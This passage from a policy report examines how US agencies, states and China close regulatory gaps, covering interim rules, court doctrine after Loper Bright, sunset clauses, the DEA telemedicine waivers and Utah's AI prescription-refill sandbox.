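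Legislation can be slower still. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down parts of section 503A, the law on pharmacy compounding, and Congress did not repair it until 2013, after contaminated injections from a Massachusetts compounder had killed dozens of people. State legislatures can be faster. New York's law on synthetic performers took effect a year after it passed. In Congress, bills on AI robocalls were still pending in May 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, 2026). One would require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated, which the FCC had proposed 21 months earlier. The FCC's proposal would also have required callers to get consent specifically for AI-generated calls and texts (Hill, *FCC proposes rules for AI-generated robocalls, texts*, 2024).

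### Skipping public comment for good cause

An agency that needs a binding rule quickly can issue an interim final rule if it finds "good cause". It must show that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publish its reasons with the rule. Good cause also lets the agency skip the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* explains.

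GAO found that agencies published about 35% of major rules without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim final rules issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them. They said that waiting would be contrary to the public interest in 75 of those cases, usually because of an emergency or a threat to safety. They called prior comment impracticable in 53, usually because of a deadline. Some gave both reasons. Most of the other rules relied on a statute that let the agency skip comments, or on a standing exception for matters such as grants.

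Agencies can issue interim rules quickly. The Department of Health and Human Services declared COVID-19 a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and issued an interim rule loosening Medicare and Medicaid requirements that April.

But an interim rule often stays in place without a final version. GAO found no later final rule for 64 of the 116. That overstates the problem somewhat, because 30 of the 116 implemented a pandemic loan program that soon ended. Even if all 30 were among the 64, agencies never finalized 34 of the other 86. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116, but comments can't improve a rule unless the agency revises it.

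Courts read the exception narrowly, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* noted in 1998, and three appeals court decisions show what they look for:

- In 2004 a court accepted aviation security rules issued without prior comment, because terrorists might have acted in the meantime.
- In 2014 a court struck down an FCC interim rule on captioned phone service. The commission said that the fund paying for the service might run out, but its records did not show that this was about to happen.
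- In 2018 a court rejected an agency's claim of urgency over fines for carmakers, because the agency had created the deadline pressure by its own delay.

The 2018 decision creates the most difficulty for regulators responding to temporary gaps. An agency has the strongest claim to an emergency soon after it learns of a harm, when it has the least evidence. If it spends a year gathering evidence, a judge may ask why it could not have taken comments during that year. The FDA would have had this problem with semaglutide and B12 mixtures, because it did not address them for almost a year after the wind-down.

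Agencies can use the good-cause exception to open regulatory gaps as well as close them. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to use the exception, where the law allows, to repeal without taking comments any regulations they consider unlawful. GAO says it is too early to know how this will change agencies' habits. If courts accept such repeals, an agency could repeal a rule within weeks, even one that took four years to write.

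### *Loper Bright*, *McLaughlin* and the weight of a ruling

From 1984, a court that found a statute ambiguous generally had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, so an agency can lose even if its reading is reasonable. They may still find the agency's view persuasive, and they still respect discretion that Congress clearly gave the agency.

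FCC rulings were also protected by the Hobbs Act. The act sends most challenges to FCC orders to the federal appeals courts and allows 60 days to file one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025). Many trial judges had concluded that after the 60 days they had to follow the FCC's reading of the law, even in lawsuits between private parties.

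The Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3 on June 20, 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial judges must interpret the statute independently while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect". The case concerned unwanted faxes, and the FCC's reading had favored the sender. Losing this protection therefore hurts both businesses that relied on a lenient ruling and consumers who relied on a strict one.

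The deadline to challenge the FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices passed in April 2024. Before *McLaughlin*, many courts would then have treated the ruling as binding. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, now expects defendants to argue that a voice generated from a real person's voice is not "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that such calls still need consent.

TCPAWorld is probably right, because the FCC applied an ordinary word in its ordinary sense. Recent decisions on text messages suggest how judges will approach the question. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) reports that one appeals court treated a text as a "call" based on the statute's plain language, without relying on the FCC. In July 2026 another appeals court held that a text is not a "telephone call" under a different part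 of the same law. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* explains that the judges asked what the phrase meant in 1991, a year before anyone sent a text, and found that dictionaries tied it to sound. A cloned voice on the phone easily meets that test, and machines could already produce speech in 1991.

The FCC's written-consent requirement for sales calls is legally weaker, since the statute requires only consent. Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright to Hold Written Consent* (2026) reports that a judge in March 2026 refused to apply the requirement and reversed an earlier decision letting the plaintiffs sue as a class. Two appeals courts had already rejected the requirement. A company whose AI agent makes sales calls may therefore still need consent, but some courts could accept spoken consent.

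A ruling is still worth issuing under these conditions because the agency can use it to tell honest companies what to expect and can rely on it in its own cases. But courts can now interpret the law differently, sometimes for years, so a careful company has to follow the strictest interpretation wherever it does business.

### The FDA's interim policy on bulk ingredients

Interim guidance has much the same strengths: it is fast, and it is clear to firms that want to obey the law. It is often all an agency can offer while it writes a rule. Critics object that it isn't binding, that "interim" can last for years, and that operators can learn from it exactly how far they may go. The FDA's policy on bulk drug substances, the raw active ingredients that compounders buy, has been in place long enough to test each of these points.

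Under section 503A, a pharmacy may use a bulk ingredient if it has an official quality standard, is part of an FDA-approved drug, or appears on a list that the FDA must create by regulation. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are in approved drugs, so a pharmacy doesn't need the list to use them. The interim policy covers ingredients that can qualify only through the list.

Congress passed this law in 1997. FDA's *Interim Policy on Compounding Using Bulk Drug Substances Under Section 503A* (2025) gives the history since then:

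- **1998:** The FDA said that it would not normally act over an ingredient that somebody had nominated for the list by a certain date, while it evaluated the ingredient.
- **1999:** It proposed a list of 20 substances.
- **2002:** It stopped work after the Supreme Court's decision on section 503A.
- **2013:** After Congress repaired the law, the FDA started again and received more than 2,000 nominations.
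- **2014:** It told pharmacies to use only ingredients that had a standard or came from an approved drug until the list was ready. Compounders objected that patients would lose treatments they were already taking.
- **2016:** The FDA gave way and issued an interim policy. It would not act over ingredients in "Category 1", which had enough supporting information to evaluate and no significant safety risk that the FDA had identified.
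- **2017:** It extended the policy to new nominations as they arrived.
- **2025:** It stopped adding newly nominated ingredients but kept the policy for those already in Category 1.

The policy does offer clarity. A pharmacist can look up whether an ingredient is in Category 1. The other conditions are also fairly easy to check. The ingredient's manufacturers must have registered with the FDA, the ingredient must come with a valid certificate of analysis, and the pharmacy must comply with the rest of section 503A.

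The policy does less well on speed. The Federal Register notice *Interim Policy on Compounding Using Bulk Drug Substances Under Section 503A* (2025) shows that the FDA published a draft of the latest version on December 7, 2023 and the final version on January 7, 2025. The 397 days between them are almost the same as the median for an ordinary binding rule in the Cato figures. To issue guidance quickly, a regulator therefore has to keep it short and skip the draft, as the FDA did when it posted its answer on B12 mixtures.

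The guidance states that it is "not binding on FDA or the public", but compounders treated it as permission. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA releases final interim guidance on bulk drug substances* (2025) told members that Category 1 substances "remain usable", and Frier Levitt's *FDA Issues Final Interim Guidances on Compounding Using Bulk Drug Substances* called the guidance "support and protection" for pharmacies. Guidance that permits something works at once because the people it affects want to rely on it. They have more reason to ask whether guidance binds them when it restricts what they do, so the objection that guidance is not binding is strongest when an agency is trying to stop conduct.

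Permission from one agency also gives only limited protection. The FDA can reverse its position, and its promise not to act does not stop a state regulator or a private plaintiff from suing.

The objection about duration is the most damaging. The 2016 policy had lasted more than ten years by the autumn of 2026, when FDA's *Bulk Drug Substances Used in Compounding Under Section 503A* still described Category 1 as covered until the agency decides on each ingredient. The volume of nominations explains only part of this. Of about 740 substances nominated by 2016, roughly 315 did not need to be on the list and 350 lacked enough evidence to evaluate. That left around 70 for the FDA to judge, though more arrived later. For each ingredient, the FDA has to review chemistry, safety, past use and effectiveness, consult an advisory committee and the body that sets drug standards, propose a rule and take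 comments. A compounder already using a Category 1 ingredient gains nothing from a final decision, since the best outcome is being allowed to keep using it.

The policy also let compounders extend the gap themselves. Between 2017 and 2025, anyone who nominated a new ingredient with adequate paperwork could get it into Category 1 unless the FDA found a significant safety risk. The agency has since acknowledged that some risks may not appear until the full evaluation. It ended this route, reasoning that after about seven years, patients were unlikely to need an ingredient nobody had yet used to continue their treatment. That reasoning is sound, but it would have applied almost as well in 2019.

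The same department has nonetheless repeated the pattern in its open-ended peptide policy of October 2026.

### Four prescriptions a month

On April 1, 2026, the FDA repeated that it tolerates small-scale copying, up to four prescriptions a month, which is a better example of how to tell operators their limit. Every pharmacy knows exactly how much copying the FDA will tolerate, but the amount is of little use to a mass seller. If each prescription covered one month, a pharmacy could serve four patients, and Medvi would have needed 62,500 pharmacies to supply its 250,000 customers. With three-month prescriptions, it would have needed nearly 21,000. A pharmacy might argue that each strength counts as a separate product, but even with ten strengths and three-month prescriptions, Medvi would have needed about 2,100. The limit also gives an ordinary pharmacist who makes an occasional copy for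 a patient less to fear, and FDA staff do not have to investigate tiny cases.

A seller can meet the FDA's 10% test for B12 mixtures by adjusting the recipe and still sell as much as before. Limits on quantity are therefore safer to publish than limits on design, at least when the operator's profit depends on volume.

### China's Interim Measures for generative AI

China's interim rules on generative AI were binding and still arrived quickly. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered content) on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published a draft of the Interim Measures for generative AI services on April 11, 2023, and adopted them in May. They took effect on August 15, 126 days after the draft and 258 days after ChatGPT's release.

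The regulator changed the draft substantially after taking comments. The draft would have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and it set out specific fines. The final measures dropped both provisions, softened the requirement that training data be accurate, and exempted developers that do not offer their systems to the public in China. A comment period of about a month was evidently enough for companies to get rid of the provisions they disliked most.

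Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats the 2022 rules as quickly obsolete because ChatGPT made even their terminology out of date. That criticism is fair if the rules are judged as a framework for chatbots. But they already required companies to disclose and label synthetic content, which includes the fake doctors and cloned voices at issue in the United States. A rule about a type of deception can therefore remain useful after the products it was written for are out of date.

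The Interim Measures have no expiry date. China has since added to them, notably with rules on labeling AI-generated content that took effect on September 1, 2025. American agencies could copy the short comment period more easily than the overall speed, because they spend much of their rulemaking time building a record that will survive a judge's review. The Chinese regulator has little reason to fear such a review.

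### Matching the instrument to the gap

When a temporary exemption ends, the agency usually needs only to issue a notice under its existing powers. The delay comes afterward, when sellers try a new argument for continuing to sell. The FDA had had its test for whether a compounded drug is a copy since 2018, and compounders had long sold customized mixtures, so it could have published the B12 example on the day it declared the semaglutide shortage over. Issuing guidance on the most likely workarounds with the notice would probably save more time than an emergency rule later.

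When it is unclear whether an old law covers the conduct, a declaratory ruling is the best first step if the agency is applying the statute's own words. The agency should explain its reading in enough detail to persuade a skeptical judge, because a court will eventually review it. If the agency wants to add a duty, such as disclosing that a voice is artificial, a ruling is likely to fail, so it should propose an ordinary rule at the same time. An interim final rule makes sense only where the agency has authority to create the duty and can document harm that will happen within the comment period. Where the statute clearly does not cover the conduct, only legislators can close the gap, and a state legislature may well act before Congress does.

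Where a clear law goes unenforced, warning letters are a reasonable start, provided that the agency sues a few of the recipients who carry on. New rules help mainly where they add a penalty, as the FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews did. The government must also collect the penalties. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued payment in two.

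## Rules that expire: sunset clauses and planned endings

Officials who act quickly usually have thin evidence, so supporters of fast rules often suggest adding a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. If nobody renews a restriction, such as a duty to label AI-generated performers, a regulatory gap opens and operators can legally do more than before. Letting an exemption expire, such as the one for drugs in shortage, closes a gap because operators can then legally do less.

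### How an end date changes what operators do

A restriction that will expire gives operators a reason to wait. A firm that doubts lawmakers will renew it can spend as little as possible on compliance, or hold a product back until the restriction lapses.

An exemption that will expire gives sellers a reason to sign up customers before the end date, especially on subscriptions, because some customers will stay and their dependence becomes an argument for an extension. A seller that plans to close also has little reason to protect its reputation.

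The end date also affects who enters. Suppose an exemption has twelve months left. A company that spends $600,000 on its own clinic and pharmacy and then earns $40,000 a month would need 15 months to recover its money, so it stays out. A company that rents both from suppliers, spends $20,000 on software and marketing (as Medvi did) and earns $10,000 a month recovers its costs in two. Even with only six months left, it would make $40,000. Cheap AI tools lower the cost of setting up. A short exemption may therefore deter mainly the firms with the most to lose.

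### The arguments for and against

The usual argument for sunsets in AI law concerns restrictions. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, gives the example of a rule that truckers must place warning triangles near a stopped truck. Applied to a driverless truck, the rule could mean paying somebody to ride along and put out triangles. An expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider such a rule. It may also help a law pass, because opponents know they will get another vote. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that statutes with sunsets are more likely to pass.

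Frazier admits that sunset clauses often fall short in practice. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a later review, then make the law permanent anyway. A vague clause also leaves firms unsure whether to adapt. Frazier proposes writing down the criteria for renewal in advance and having outside researchers, such as university law centers, apply them.

Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve lawmaking. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that a sunset changes only what happens if nobody acts, but that this matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard. It moves the burden of assembling votes from opponents who want to repeal a law to supporters who want to keep it. Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed when supporters failed to extend it. Gersen favors temporary laws for newly recognized risks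 because lawmakers can use what they learn between votes.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, recommends a presumption against sunset clauses because each renewal lets legislators extract favors from interest groups, and because firms and governments can't plan around a law that may expire. Much of Kysar's evidence comes from tax law, where more than a hundred provisions were due to expire in the early 2000s, compared with fewer than two dozen a decade earlier. Congress liked temporary tax cuts partly because they look cheaper under its budget rules. That motive has little to do with AI, and Kysar's presumption is weaker for emergencies and experiments, so the two scholars are closer on temporary AI rules than their titles suggest.

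The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared sunset clauses and experimental laws in the United States and Europe, argues that such laws can be compatible with legal certainty if lawmakers announce the end date and the evaluation in advance. A "permanent" law can also change at any time. Her argument is convincing as long as lawmakers keep to the date.

Whether a temporary law will be renewed is partly predictable. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would otherwise return, rather than on the merits of the temporary one. The same reasoning helps predict agency decisions. The FDA, for example, was content for the ordinary ban on copying drugs to return, so the shortage exemption ended.

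### What the states found

US states have the longest modern record with sunset laws. The first state law dates from 1976, and about half the states eventually passed one. In the usual process, which Baugus and Bose describe in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, legislative staff or state auditors review an agency or law every four to twelve years and recommend keeping it, changing it or letting it end. In Texas, a commission also holds public hearings, and an agency closes automatically if lawmakers do nothing. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the Texas commission reviewed 13 state bodies in the 2024–2025 cycle and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations.

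*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a study of state data from 1963 to 2022. The study found that sunsets on agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied a lot between states. Sunsets on rules helped only where legislators actually reviewed the rules and the rules lapsed by default. Otherwise, the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

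Sunset review seems to have been symbolic in Idaho. The Idaho Freedom Foundation quotes a researcher who found that rules there "are more or less automatically extended." But the review was burdensome enough that agencies may have issued more temporary rules to avoid it.

These studies are evidence that sunset clauses can reduce the number of rules. They are much weaker evidence that the clauses protect the public, because counting rules does not show whether those that lapsed were obsolete or useful.

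### The telemedicine waivers

The pandemic waivers for controlled drugs, on which Done Global built its business, are a good test of how end dates on exemptions work, because officials have set an end date for them five times. The waivers suspended the in-person examination that the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires. The act makes an exception for public health emergencies, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used in two letters in March 2020. It makes another for clinicians with a special registration, which the DEA was to create.

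DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) gives the history:

| Published | New end date | Days left when published | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | November 11, 2023, or a year later for existing patients | 1 | The emergency was ending, and proposed permanent rules had drawn 38,369 comments |
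| October 10, 2023 | December 31, 2024 | 32 | The DEA had just held public sessions on possible safeguards |
| November 19, 2024 | December 31, 2025 | 42 | To avoid lapses in care and gain time to write permanent rules |
| December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2026 | 0 | To avoid a "telemedicine cliff" before the DEA finished those rules |

The DEA published a permanent rule on December 2, 2026, 29 days before the waivers were due to end. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027 and creates the special registration that Congress provided for 18 years earlier. One version of the registration covers lower-risk controlled drugs, such as sleep medicines (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). A second adds stimulants such as Adderall, but only for clinicians in seven specialties, including psychiatry.

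Most patients will notice no change on January 1, 2027, because clinicians can't register yet. The DEA expects to open applications by June 15. *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (DEA, 2026) therefore continues the temporary authority until August 15, and clinicians who apply by then may keep prescribing while they wait for a decision. DEA (2026) promises an end to "recurring temporary extensions", but the seven-and-a-half-month transition works much like a fifth extension.

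The DEA had good reasons not to let the waivers lapse. If they had lapsed, even established patients would have needed an in-person visit before their next prescription, according to *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026). The agency cited unpublished data from 258 health care organizations, where about 7 million of 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions in 2024 were written without a prior examination. It also pointed to Medicare, whose separate telemedicine waivers Congress let expire on September 30, 2025. Telemedicine visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the next 17 days.

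But each extension also made the next one harder to refuse, since more patients came to depend on the waivers. The DEA also kept the terms the same every time. After Done's executives were arrested, it renewed the full set of waivers twice, though it could have added a reporting duty. Prosecutors, rather than the end dates, stopped the exploitation of this gap.

Kysar's worry about lobbying at renewal also has some support here. The DEA's 2025 proposal would have limited telemedicine to half of a clinician's prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs it covered, such as stimulants. The American Medical Association, which had opposed that limit, welcomed its removal in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*. The association said the limit would disrupt necessary care, which may be true, but it also represents the clinicians the limit would have constrained.

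### Utah's AI law and the health department's rule

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect on May 1, 2024, has an end date. It requires licensed professionals, such as nurses and accountants, to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that the act was originally due to expire on May 7, 2025.

Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) was written only to move the act's expiration date to July 1, 2027. According to LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions*, lawmakers introduced the bill on February 24 and finished work on it 11 days later, on March 7. It became law on March 25, 43 days before the act would have lapsed.

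Along with the renewal, the legislature passed a companion bill that narrowed the act. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) treats that bill as the more important change. So lawmakers did reconsider the law, as supporters of sunsets hope, instead of renewing it routinely. But they had less than ten months of experience with it, and they might have amended it without a deadline. In the same session they passed a separate law on mental health chatbots, which no expiry date had forced them to consider.

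On January 19, 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the US health department (HHS) issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless staff reviewed them by a deadline, which was five years for most older regulations. The department's secretary could postpone an expiry once, by up to a year, and there was no exception for emergencies.

HHS had rushed the rule through in 76 days, though almost all of the more than 500 written comments opposed it. A California county and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, and the department postponed the rule twice. HHS (2022) then withdrew it before it took effect, explaining that about 12,400 of its 18,000 regulatory sections were over ten years old and would have needed review in the first five years. The department also raised its estimate of the time an assessment would take from 3–10 hours to 40–100 hours.

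A new administration with different priorities wrote this explanation, but its estimate of hours is more believable because each assessment would have required a public notice, data collection, consultation and a published analysis. One commenter objected that the backlog will only grow if nobody sets a deadline. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for a smaller program of reviews than for mass expiry. If staff had fallen behind, protections would have disappeared without anyone deciding to end them. HHS also concluded that ending regulations without considering the reasons for each one was unlawful, so an agency that wants its own rules to expire in bulk may lose in court.

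Reviews without an expiry date have a mixed record. Frazier notes that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A 2014 study found that 22 agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text in 90% of hundreds of reviews. Officials' willingness to change rules seems to matter at least as much as the threat of expiry.

### When waiting is worth more than acting

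Regulators can also avoid a bad rule by waiting. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Rinehart argues that regulators who wait keep the option of acting when they know more, and that a hasty rule destroys the value of this option. Existing law limits the damage in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection and product recall powers.

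An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a state is considering restricting a new AI sales practice that has a 40% chance of being harmful and a 60% chance of being harmless. The restriction does $10 million of net good a year if the practice is harmful and $10 million of net damage a year if it is harmless. Everybody will know which it is after one year. The state looks five years ahead, and nobody ever repeals a permanent rule.

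In the first year the restriction is worth (0.4 × $10 million) − (0.6 × $10 million) = −$2 million on average. A permanent rule repeats that loss for five years. If the state waits, it loses nothing in the first year and then restricts the practice only if it is harmful, which is worth 0.4 × 4 × $10 million = $16 million. If it acts now with a one-year end date and renews the rule only if the practice is harmful, it gets the same $16 million minus the first year's $2 million. The table shows how the totals change with the assumptions, in millions of dollars:

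| Assumption | Permanent rule now | Wait a year | Rule now, with a one-year end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −10 | +16 | +14 |
| The chance of harm is 60% | +10 | +24 | +26 |
| Once the harm is known, a new rule takes another 401 days | −10 | +11.6 | +14 |
| Nobody learns anything without reports that the rule requires | −10 | 0 | +14 |
| Lawmakers always renew the rule | −10 | +16 | −10 |
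| Lawmakers forget to renew a needed rule half the time | −10 | +16 | +6 |
| Existing law prevents much of the harm, so the rule does only $4 million of good a year | −22 | +6.4 | +2 |

With the original numbers, waiting is better by only $2 million. Each year of delay after the harm becomes clear costs $4 million on average, so a six-month delay erases that advantage. The FCC ruled on AI-generated voices in 84 days, which would be fast enough, but the median federal rule takes 401 days.

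Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest where an agency can act quickly and existing law gives real protection in the meantime. The existing law on invented doctors in advertisements is strong as written, but regulators have barely used it. The type of rule also affects what can be learned, since a disclosure rule can produce information because the practice continues, but a ban may stop anyone from finding out whether the practice was harmful.

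An end date is useful only if someone then decides whether to renew the rule. If renewal is automatic, a temporary rule has the same value in the table as a permanent one.

### Drafting an ending

Drafters must first choose whether a temporary rule ends on a fixed date or when a specified event occurs. Firms and patients can plan around a fixed date, but it may arrive while the reason for the rule persists, as the DEA repeatedly found. An event, such as the end of a drug shortage, is tied more closely to that reason, but an official has to declare it and opponents can dispute it in court, as the compounders did. For an exemption, a sensible compromise is to end it when the event occurs or on a final date that only the legislature can extend, whichever comes first.

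The wind-down period should last about as long as customers need to find a substitute. Medicare patients had no wind-down in 2025, and their visits fell immediately. Compounders of weight-loss drugs got 60 or 90 days. The DEA's wind-down is seven and a half months, mostly because the agency needs that time to open its own application system.

A rule can also expire later for existing customers than for new ones. The first telemedicine extension would have worked this way, giving patients who had a remote prescriber by November 11, 2023 another year. That would have protected people who depended on the waivers without letting operators keep growing, but it also gave companies six months to sign people up before the cutoff. Using the announcement date as the cutoff would have prevented most of any rush to enroll patients. The DEA replaced the plan a month before the cutoff, so nobody knows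 how it would have worked.

It also matters who has to renew a rule. The DEA and HHS could extend the telemedicine waivers themselves, and the fourth time they did so without taking comments first. Only Congress could extend Medicare's waivers, and it let them lapse and did not restore them until November. Exemptions that operators exploit should be hard to renew, so that they end if officials are distracted. Protections that people rely on should be easy to renew, or should continue until lawmakers vote to end them.

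When officials adopt a temporary rule, they should decide what data they will need when it expires. When the DEA extended its waivers for the fourth time, almost six years after the first letter, it relied on a stakeholder's summary of unpublished data to show how many prescriptions were at stake. Under the permanent rule, pharmacies do not have to report data on special registration prescriptions until January 2028, and clinicians do not have to until 2032. If the first extension had required reporting, the DEA would have had more than three years of data before it chose the permanent rules.

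Finally, before drafters close a loophole, they should look for the one operators would use next, as the FDA could have done with B12 mixtures. In telemedicine, the most likely one is the in-person examination. A clinician who has examined a patient once, even for something else, can prescribe to that patient remotely for as long as they like without the new registration. A company could therefore avoid the registration by arranging one short visit per patient, so the DEA should watch for clinics that see large numbers of patients exactly once.

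## Supervised trials, automatic triggers and duties on intermediaries

In a supervised trial, usually called a regulatory sandbox, a firm may do something for a limited time that a rule forbids or doesn't clearly allow, if it keeps to agreed safeguards and sends the regulator data. The DEA, by contrast, asked for no data from the companies that used its telemedicine waivers. Regulators can also set an automatic trigger, which starts a review or a restriction when a measure such as monthly sales passes a fixed level. Or they can require intermediaries, the companies that operators depend on to reach customers, to check who they serve.

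### Utah's automated prescription refills

Utah has published an unusual amount about its trial of AI prescription refills. Under the Utah Code, the state can sign an agreement that lets a company use AI where a law would otherwise prevent it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the terms, and the agency that enforces the law must also sign.

Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025 and began refilling prescriptions in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, allows Doctronic's software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to a pharmacy. The state's licensing division promised not to treat this as unlicensed practice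 for 12 months and waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records for each patient.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software then checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and approves the refill or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the trial began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression.

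Under the agreement, doctors check less as the trial goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What licensed doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every refill, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every refill, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of refills each month |

These numbers are small for judging safety. If doctors found no dangerous refill among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). A clean record through phase two would lower that limit to 0.24%. If one refill in 1,000 is dangerous and the software handles 10,000 a month in phase three, ten patients a month would be at risk, and the sample would include at most one of them on average. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each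 group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, which makes sense because the drugs differ in risk.

### Results and objections

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. The software recommended a refill in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended refills and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

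A second doctor then reviewed the refills that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended refills. This method favours approval, because a second opinion sought only on the doubtful cases can raise the approval rate but not lower it. Neither doctor would have approved the remaining refills, about 30 in every 1,000, on the information the software had gathered. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

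After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

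On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked that the trial be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill requires a new clinical judgment. Its chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

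The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor still approved every refill and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This is a good answer for phase one, which adds only some paperwork to ordinary care, but a much weaker one for the later phases, which the board had more reason to fear. The board was right about consultation, and the office now brings new proposals to a working group of board members. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

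The board's standard may be stricter than normal practice, since doctors often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made this comparison when considering whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah later showed the board, lists better record requirements among the changes to the trial.

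Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The company's only published study compared its diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 telehealth consultations, and they matched about 80% of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe, so the study gave the state little evidence about the refills it was about to permit.

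Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, criticized the contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries, according to TechTarget. The office replies that a licensed doctor's name is on every refill, that the company must carry insurance or insure itself, and that patients can still sue. But in the 2025 agreement, the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on refills that the software authorized. Patients can therefore sue the named doctor, but the doctor has little reason to worry about professional discipline. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports the trial, considers such protection an advantage because clinicians can take part without risking their licenses. That argument is stronger for pharmacists, who merely receive the refills, than for doctors whom Doctronic pays.

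### What sandboxes can and can't reach

Utah knew Doctronic's launch date in advance and received monthly reports, so there was effectively no notice lag, compared with about eight months for Medvi. However, a sandbox attracts firms that a rule would otherwise stop. Medvi was already selling without seeking approval, so it had no reason to apply for supervision.

A state also can't waive federal law. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought its permission.

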